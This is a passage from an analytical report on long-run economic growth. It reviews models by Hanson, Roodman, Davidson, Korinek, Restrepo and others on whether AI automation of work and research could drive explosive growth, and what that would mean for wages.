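Growth since then has also been slower than the model implies. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of over 11% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson attributes this to the slow transition from farming to industry, but his equation still implies growth of between 5% and 6% a year at the transition date of 2020. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

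To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will speed up growth about as much as earlier modes did. Farming doubled the economy about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

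Three modes provide only two transitions. Hanson adds a third by comparing hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, but brain size isn't economic output. The result also depends heavily on how he divides up the past. An alternative four-mode model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, and gives a next doubling time from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June of that year.

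The timing is no more certain. If industry multiplied output as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. When Hanson fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it put the industrial handover in 2060 instead of 2020 and implied that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. The four-mode model came much closer on the same test, with 35-fold growth.

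Even the doubling time of the hunting mode depends on a few guesses, mainly that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found what appears to be an arithmetic error in the second figure. It comes from multiplying an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, but the product is 9.65 million. The source's author agreed that there was probably an error. The larger figure exceeds the usual estimate of 4 million people for 10,000 BCE, so using it would mean the population did not grow over the last 740,000 years of hunting.

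Hanson's forecast is therefore a weak inference. Growth sped up enormously at least twice, and few people living beforehand could have expected it, so there is reason to take seriously a third speed-up, perhaps through the emulated minds that Hanson later wrote about. But this history provides almost no evidence about whether output would then double in weeks or in years.

### Roodman's random histories

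David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating process but added chance. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions can shift the course of growth for centuries, and a smooth curve has no room for them. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is roughly

s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is the feedback from a larger economy to faster growth, through investment in people, machines and ideas. The second, δ, covers steady losses such as forgotten knowledge and worn-out equipment. In full, the equation is

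dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where dW is a random step in each instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it lets him calculate the exact probability of each level of output at any later date. The price is that B controls both the acceleration and the way randomness grows with the economy, which may not match real history.

He fitted the model to gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when he puts it at $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the size of the economy raises the feedback part of its growth rate by about 46%. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, shows simulated histories that all start from the same point in 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, and others haven't done so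 by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from 2019, half reach infinite output by 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity merely possible, but in the fitted model it is almost certain. The tiny probability assumes that the equation is right, however, and the median date moves when he changes the data:

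| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred version | 2047 |
| All estimates raised to allow for error, the oldest most | 2043 |
| All estimates lowered in the same way | 2050 |
| Prehistory back to 1 million BCE added | 2041 |
| Prehistory added, with yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, but stopping in 2000 | 2031 |

In the last row, adding the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019 moved the predicted singularity sixteen years later, so it was only three years closer. When Roodman fits the model to population, the median date is 2175. The model fails completely for output per person, since its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

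He also tests the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and comparing its predictions with what followed. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while every observation since 1990 has been low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but output rose above the earlier trend in the nineteenth century and has fallen below it in recent decades.

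### What an infinite forecast means

Roodman thinks the forecast is more than a mathematical accident, though he doesn't expect infinite output. Standard growth models since the 1950s settle into steady growth because they assume technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of the economy. If a richer economy can instead invest in better technology, the models produce steady growth only in a special case.

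He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by the amount of output at the start of that generation. If technology never changed, the other inputs would double to 2 and then to 4, and output would double with them. If technology doubles too, the other inputs also become twice as productive, so output quadruples to 4. In the next generation, every input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because everyone can use an improvement in technology at once, whereas only one person at a time can use a given plough.

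What would stop this from reaching infinity? Roodman gives three answers:

- **Delay.** His equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, which rules out infinite output but not enormous output.
- **Behaviour.** The model fixes the share of output that people invest in each input. They would surely change it if growth reached extraordinary rates.
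- **Energy and nature.** Production uses up natural resources and depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When Roodman adds a resource that growth depletes, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses to almost nothing.

He therefore takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash, with AI as the most plausible cause of an upward explosion. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued in 2001 that a singularity in a model is an idealisation that signals an approaching change of regime. Such fits determine a date poorly. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette fitted world population with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, changing the exponent only slightly between fits. A change of regime can also be a slowdown, as happened with population growth.

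### One curve or a few jumps?

Choosing between Roodman's reading and Hanson's would require good data from before 1700, and these don't exist. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas most researchers use, as admitting that they occasionally guessed at their early figures. One climate database gives the uncertainty as plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. The compilers of different sources copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the fact that their figures rarely differ by more than 30% is weak evidence of accuracy.

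Estimates of output are weaker still. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. World estimates of income exist for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average world income falls between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. For most of the period, then, the output figures depend on guesses about population. Roodman's checks for error raise or lower all the early figures together, so they can't show whether growth between them was smooth or came in bursts.

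Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this evidence, argued the case for jumps on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. He found it hard to believe that one equation with a few fixed numbers could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies, since each grew for different reasons. Radiocarbon dates from several regions suggest that population surged when intensive farming arrived there, though he gave about a one-in-three chance that such data are no help in telling the two views apart. When he fitted population estimates up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration apart from noise, but its upper end is close to Roodman's figure.

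Another participant replied that if the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have been slower in the earlier period. This is a good argument that growth accelerated before industrialization, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration was gradual.

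Replying to Garfinkel in the comments, Roodman pointed out that much of the criticism was aimed at Kremer's claim that B equals 1, whereas any B above zero leads to a singularity. He also objected that neither side can say which story fits better without stating how large and how independent the errors should be, which Hanson's paper doesn't do. But he conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past. He added that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from sophisticated mathematics than from an informal argument.

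He did not think that jumps make a singularity much less likely. If each new mode arrives sooner and grows faster than the last, growth can also reach infinity in finite time through a series of jumps. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point in *A note on historical economic growth*. Both readings allow for another great acceleration this century, and the one Hanson describes would reach physical limits within a few decades of its start. Karnofsky grants that growth modes have no strong reason to follow a regular pattern, and that his wider case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if past growth turned out not to have accelerated continuously.

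The historical evidence shows that growth of 2% or 3% a year is not a law of nature, since that rate is only about two centuries old, but it can't support a date for a singularity. The most reliable data are the least favourable to a singularity because they cover the decades since 1960, when growth stopped accelerating. Kremer's loop explains both the long acceleration and its end. It also implies that another acceleration depends on whether machines can make up for the researchers lost to slower population growth. Ten thousand years of data can't show whether they can, because people did all the research in that time.

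## What happens to growth and wages when machines can do human work?

Machines could speed up growth without doing any research if they could replace human workers in every job. Investors could then expand the workforce by building more machines whenever it was profitable, instead of waiting for people to be born and trained.

### Why capital needs workers, and what changes if it doesn't

Adding machines to a fixed number of workers raises output by less and less, because each worker can use only so many. Meanwhile the machines wear out. If people invest a share s of output, Y, and a share δ of capital, K, wears out each year, capital changes by

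dK/dt = sY − δK

Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 and a yearly output of 100. People invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Investment is 25 and wear is 15, so capital grows by 10, or 3.3%. If output is proportional to the cube root of capital, as is commonly assumed, it grows by only 1.1%. Wear rises in proportion to capital, but investment rises more slowly, so growth slows. It stops when capital reaches 645 and output reaches 129, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out capital. Only better technology or more workers can raise output further.

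Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the capital then doubles output, because the new machines include the workers who run them. If we leave out what people produce, which soon becomes comparatively small,

Y = AK

where A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Substituting this into the equation for capital gives a growth rate of sA − δ. If A stays at the example's starting value of 1/3, the economy grows at 3.3% a year forever, without any new technology.

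Replacing workers therefore ends diminishing returns, but it isn't enough for explosive growth. To grow by 30% a year with the same rates of saving and wear, the economy needs an A of 1.4, so machines must produce output worth as much as they are about every eight and a half months. Growth accelerates only if A rises. For example, in an illustration by Trammell and Korinek, robots double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. If A grows at a constant percentage rate, output follows a double exponential, which never becomes infinite.

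### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, estimates how fast such an economy might grow under deliberately cautious assumptions. His production function is

Y = A·L^0.25·K^0.5·M^0.02

where A is now general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes both people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year.

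At first, intelligent machines cost too much for anyone to build. Computers make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers, and labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from people to computers. Growth before and after is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%

At 45% growth, the economy doubles every 18 months. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If those prices stayed constant after the transition, Hanson's formula would give 4.3% growth, the same as before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on a more recent model in *Discussion*, report that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. With an 8% annual decline, the formula gives growth of about 14%.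 However, progress in the parallel chips used for AI has lasted longer.

Hanson also assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, and that a richer economy doesn't improve its technology any faster. Both assumptions make growth slower. Growth is faster because he assumes that nothing wears out and that investors can have any number of machines instantly. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rises from 18 to 27 months.

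In a more gradual version, computers first take over the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Each job done better makes the others more valuable, so people in the remaining jobs benefit. The change could still be quick. If jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in about four years.

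Eventually, a worker can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Wages then fall with computer prices, halving about every two years, and may drop below what a person needs to live. People's total income could still rise rapidly if they kept a constant share of the capital, but someone who owned nothing would be ruined.

The machine workers could be AI programs or "uploads", Hanson's earlier term for brain emulations. His equations are the same for both. Growth can accelerate in his model without anyone merging with a machine, and the other models in this section don't require a merger either.

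### Davidson's case for 30% growth

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, generalises the argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, and so was labour until richer parents stopped having more children. Machine workers would make labour accumulable again and restore Kremer's feedback from output to ideas, so growth would tend to accelerate. Davidson finds that many standard models lead to explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough, including models designed to explain the twentieth century's steady growth.

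He adds that lack of precedent is a poor reason to rule out 30% growth. In Roodman's data, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early figures are largely guesses, but the rise to 3% is well established, and a forecaster in 1400 who relied only on precedent would not have predicted it.

Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a chance of more than 10% that AI causes explosive growth this century. Without such AI he expects growth to slow, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly. In the most recent survey he found, every expert was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, but the survey didn't prompt them to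 consider advanced AI. His 30% now looks low given the progress in AI since 2021, though that progress is only weak evidence about how advanced AI would affect the economy.

### How many machine workers could an economy afford?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that growth could become explosive without any technical progress, provided machine workers are cheap. In their model, labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and people can invest in both. If c is the cost of an AI system that replaces one worker, growth exceeds 30% a year when

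c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They assume that such a system needs 10^15 operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing power costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough.

This result is sensitive to its inputs. If the brain needs 10^16 operations per second, the cost rises to $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce. The 20% figure also ignores depreciation. At about 30% a year, depreciation doubles the required investment to 40% of output, which only a few East Asian countries have managed. The 40% figure is more realistic, because the $15,000 estimate assumes that a chip works for three years. The calculation also omits robots. An industrial robot costs about $100,000, and if every machine worker needed one, people would have to invest 83% of output by the same formula. Many jobs need no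 robot, and both chips and robots should get cheaper, so the argument is fairly strong for office work and weaker for the whole economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two other arguments for explosive growth. One is Davidson's feedback from output to ideas, and the other is a one-time jump in output. If machines with practically unlimited capacity did 90% of tasks, output might rise a hundredfold, and growth would average over 30% a year if the rise took less than about 17 years. They consider the jump their weakest argument, partly because they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

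They also review nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Main reply | Chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Countries would compete for huge gains, and cheaper computing makes limits harder to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
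| Automation is slow | It would take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More machine workers could be enough without new ideas | Very unlikely |
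| People prefer human services | Output could still rise eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed human | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. Several objections that are each unlikely to succeed can together leave only an even chance of explosive growth. For example, if the five objections rated "unlikely" to succeed each had a 10% chance and the four rated "very unlikely" each had a 3% chance, at least one would succeed almost half the time. This assumes the objections are independent. Erdil and Besiroglu think they tend to succeed or fail together,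 which lowers the combined risk. The ratings are judgements, and the largest uncertainty may be whether any model built on past growth still works in such a different economy. For instance, a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back the rest.

### The knife-edge objection

Y = AK produces endless growth only because the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If output is AK^a instead and a is slightly below 1, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and growth eventually stops. If a is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Critics object that a forecast shouldn't depend on such a precise value.

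Small changes can greatly alter the results of Hanson's model. In one variation, technology improves as people gain experience in production. Moving just under 4% of labour's exponent from people to machines then shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving the full 4% makes growth accelerate without limit.

But even with an exponent below 1, the economy may grow enormously before growth becomes slow. In the earlier example with A = 1.4, capital initially grows by 30% a year. With an exponent of 0.9, it still grows by 23% a year after a tenfold increase and 13% after a thousandfold increase. With an exponent of 0.7, the growth rate falls to 13% after a tenfold increase, and capital stops growing after increasing about 650-fold. The objection is a good reason to doubt that output will become infinite, but it rules out decades of very fast growth only if the exponent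 is well below 1.

Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about land. If landowners earn 5% of income and everything else can grow, the exponent on capital is 0.95. Long-run growth is then constant and equals the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. Before automation, with an exponent of about a third, the same progress produces growth of 1.5%.

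Erdil and Besiroglu reply that technology also improves as people invest more in research. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that technology rises with research investment to the power of 0.32. A tenfold increase in research therefore roughly doubles the level of technology. If research investment grows in step with capital, the effective exponent is a + 0.32, which exceeds 1 whenever a is above 0.68. Hanson's exponents sum to 0.77, so even his cautious model would meet this condition. The weak point is the 0.32 estimate, because it is based on research done by people in the US economy. If returns to research fell as machines did more of it, a would have to be higher for the effective exponent to exceed 1.

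Davidson adds that forecasts of steady growth have the same problem. Most models produce steady growth only in a special case, as Roodman noted, and Davidson argues that there is rarely a good reason to expect that case. He discusses one exception, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research over more and more products, keeping growth steady. This would require the number of firms to grow faster than the population, which he finds implausible because many markets have become more concentrated.

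### When wages fall and when they rise

Workers could receive a tiny share of a huge output and still be well paid. Suppose again that capital grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages rise 5.5-fold, although labour's share of income falls from 50% to 9%. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages don't change, and labour's share falls to 1%.

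Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Newcomers with different skills raise existing workers' total wages, though people whose jobs the newcomers do best may earn less. But wages can fall when robots compete with people for capital. In one of their models, investors can build either robots that work alone or equipment for human workers. As robots get better, investors build more of them and less equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of output where people work, doubling the robots' efficiency lowers wages by 29% unless people's own technology also improves.

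Slow progress in robotics would only delay full automation. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to artificial general intelligence, defined here as AI that can do every task people can. In the model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and tasks are ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As machines take over the simpler tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and wages stay high as long as those tasks need more workers. Eventually too few tasks are left to keep everyone busy, so some people go back to work that machines can do, and all wages fall to the cost of using a machine instead.

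This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), with capital and labour measured in comparable units. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, so wages would collapse at 82% automation if nobody added capital. More investment raises this threshold. They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
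| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the model, output grows by 18% a year in the long run after full automation, but wages are permanently 64% below their starting level. The 18% growth rate requires people to invest 56% of output. If they invested 25%, growth would be only 2.5% a year, since A is 0.5 and a tenth of the capital wears out annually. Full automation therefore reliably lowers wages in the model, but it produces fast growth only if people save an unusually large share of output.

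Rapid automation can also be very good for workers if some tasks always remain for them. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wage growth is highest, approaching 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 9%, investment can't keep up and wages grow more slowly, and above 18% wages collapse.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that wages will settle at the value of the computing needed to replace a worker. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing. Machines will then do all "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts. If Q is the economy's computing and H is the computing that could replace all human workers, output in the simplest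 case is

Y = A(Q + H)

A worker is worth exactly as much as the computing that could do the same job. People in supplementary work earn even less, since otherwise firms would automate it. Because computing power (Q) keeps growing while human labour (H) doesn't, wages stay constant and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times as much computing power as all the machines. Computing power would have to grow roughly eight-million-fold for labour's share of income to fall to about 1%. The stock of AI chips has doubled about every ten months, according to Trammell and Korinek. At that pace, the eight-million-fold increase would take 19 years.

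Wages keep falling in Hanson's model but level off in Restrepo's because the two models treat inputs other than computing and labor differently. In Hanson's model, computers need other capital, which grows more slowly, so each additional computer adds less to output. In Restrepo's, computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so each additional unit of computing adds the same amount to output.

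Restrepo concludes from the same assumption that total wages will be higher than before AI. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they would join the AI economy only if they earned at least as much as in the zone. The argument fails if the zone needs land or materials that the AI economy can outbid it for. It also applies only to workers as a group. A person's wage can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with their skill could do. Restrepo expects a smoother decline if AI can already do the work but computing is still too scarce to automate it all at once.

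Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work, and they could lose when machines do the rest. Workers could also earn less than they contribute if AI owners gained enough political power to change how society distributes income.

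Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed supply of minerals, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns, even if some tasks always remain for people. Trammell and Korinek are less pessimistic when technology keeps improving. If landowners earn 5% of income and all technical progress goes into machines, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20, though they fall if the two are perfect substitutes. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so wages could keep rising for a long time if machines remained even slightly imperfect substitutes for people.

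## When does automating research make growth run away?

Machines that can design better machines may or may not set off an intelligence explosion, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra research effort each improvement provides. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A growing number of machine researchers could then be enough only to keep progress going at its old pace.

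### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and from the technology already achieved. Most recent papers use a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of a technology. In this section it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work the software can do on a given computer. R is research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves.

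Suppose that research effort stays fixed at 1 and that S also starts at 1. The equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1−β), and the sign of β decides what happens:

| β | S at time t | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + t | Subexponential (a straight line) |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | Subexponential |
| 0 | e^t | Exponential |
| −0.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | Infinite at t = 2 |
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | Infinite at t = 1 |

In practice β is above 0. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that keeping up the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development has taken more and more researchers. With λ = 1, research effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology to keep that rate steady. If the number of human researchers were fixed, the percentage rate of progress would therefore fall.

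Machine researchers change this because they run on the technology they improve. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1+λ−β)

Growth now runs away if λ is greater than β. This can happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the machine workforce grows fast enough to compensate. In Kremer's loop, growth in the human population once compensated in the same way.

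### Solomonoff's version

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. As Ord retells it, engineers had been doubling computer speed at regular intervals, say every two years. If AI took over their work, the first doubling would still take two years. The AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. Computer speed would become infinite after four years.

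Solomonoff's example has λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. With a larger β, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.2, the singularity arrives after 4.7 years instead of four, and if β is 0.9, it takes about 30 years. At β = 1, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to β when β is close to 1, which is about where recent estimates put it for AI software.

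### Feedback through technology and through output

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the loop to the whole economy. Their model has two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs between fields of research, because better software and chips provide more machine researchers, which improve software, chips and everything else. Economic feedback, which Davidson described in 2021, runs from output to ideas, because a richer economy can buy more computers to run machine researchers.

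One can find the condition for runaway growth by following growth rates around the loop. Let g be the growth rate of machine labour. Machine labour grows with the efficiency of software (S), with the computing power that a dollar buys (H), and with spending on computers, which grows in line with output (Y):

g = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Suppose AI does a share fS of research tasks in software, fH in hardware, and fA in all other technology. If the number of human researchers is fixed, research effort on software grows at fS·g. Effort has to grow βS times as fast as the technology, so software improves at fS·g/βS. Likewise, hardware improves at fH·g/βH and all other technology at fA·g/βA.

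Output grows for two reasons. AI does a share fY of the labour in ordinary production, which adds fY·g. Better general technology adds fA·g/((1−α)βA), where α is the exponent on ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles. The division by 1−α is there because a more productive economy also builds more of this capital. Adding everything up, growth in machine labour at rate g leads to further growth at g multiplied by

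fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA)

If this sum exceeds 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the one before, and the growth rate rises until something outside the model stops it. Davidson and colleagues call this "explosive", referring to the rising growth rate rather than the 30% threshold used in this report. If the sum is below 1, the loop speeds up growth but cannot sustain it without other inputs, such as more people.

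They put βS at about 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. The last two figures match estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared progress in various fields with the research that went into them. Erdil and Besiroglu's exponent of 0.32 is the same estimate in another form, since 1/3.1 is 0.32. With α at a third, the sum can be worked out by hand for three cases:

| Where AI does the work | Weight | 13% of tasks everywhere | 20% of hardware research only | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
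|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 1/(0.67 × 3.1) = 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 7.48 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.32 |

Automating 13% of tasks everywhere, or 20% of hardware research alone, roughly reaches the threshold of 1. Automating all ordinary production and nothing else gives exactly 1, which matches the Y = AK economy, where growth is steady. Automating all research outside computing gives only 0.48, because economy-wide technology has become much harder to improve.

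These low thresholds depend mostly on hardware. Chips have improved extraordinarily fast compared with the growth in research on them, which makes βH small and gives hardware two-thirds of the total weight. βH could well rise as chips approach physical limits. If it were 0.4, the threshold for equal automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 20%. Chan and colleagues also note that Bloom and colleagues measured research in dollars, so the data include spending on equipment as well as people. Adding machine researchers without more laboratories and test factories would probably achieve less.

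Passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast straight away. Suppose AI does all software research and βS is 0.95, so the loop is only just strong enough to accelerate. Software would have to become about a million times as efficient before its growth rate doubled.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when AI will achieve it. Reaching infinity also requires that the values of β hold however advanced the technology becomes, and that higher output keeps funding more machine labour. The simple condition above also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between automated tasks and those left to people, so that extra machine labour always helps. Davidson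 and colleagues find that stricter bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

AI may already do more than 13% of software research at some companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. But this is one company's own measure, and we can infer little from it about hardware research or the rest of the economy.

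### How well do researchers know β?

Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can use better software almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They first estimate how large the machine workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens when working on research tasks for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

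They measure the strength of the loop using Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. A ratio above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Across three subfields of AI, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include ratios below 1, at which progress would fade.

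Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings have, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. Infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite about two months after the tenfold speed-up. In reality, some limit that the equation omits would have to slow progress before then.

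The calculation also relies on a surprisingly high value of λ, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers get in one another's way. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so one could instead lower both and keep the ratio. The tenfold speed-up would then take 23 months, which isn't very different, but the example shows that more than the ratio needs to be right.

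The underlying data are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. Most of the progress also happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true ratio lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio.

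Data on other kinds of software aren't much better. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws on several areas, including computer chess, but finds that software progress is rarely measured often. Epoch AI's more recent article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better training data, or from a few inventions that help more as models get larger, rather than from a steady stream of new algorithms. If so, a million machine researchers looking for algorithms might achieve much less than past trends suggest.

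Several of these studies also share authors or estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both the economy-wide model and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues draw on Whitfill's estimates.

### Has the loop already started?

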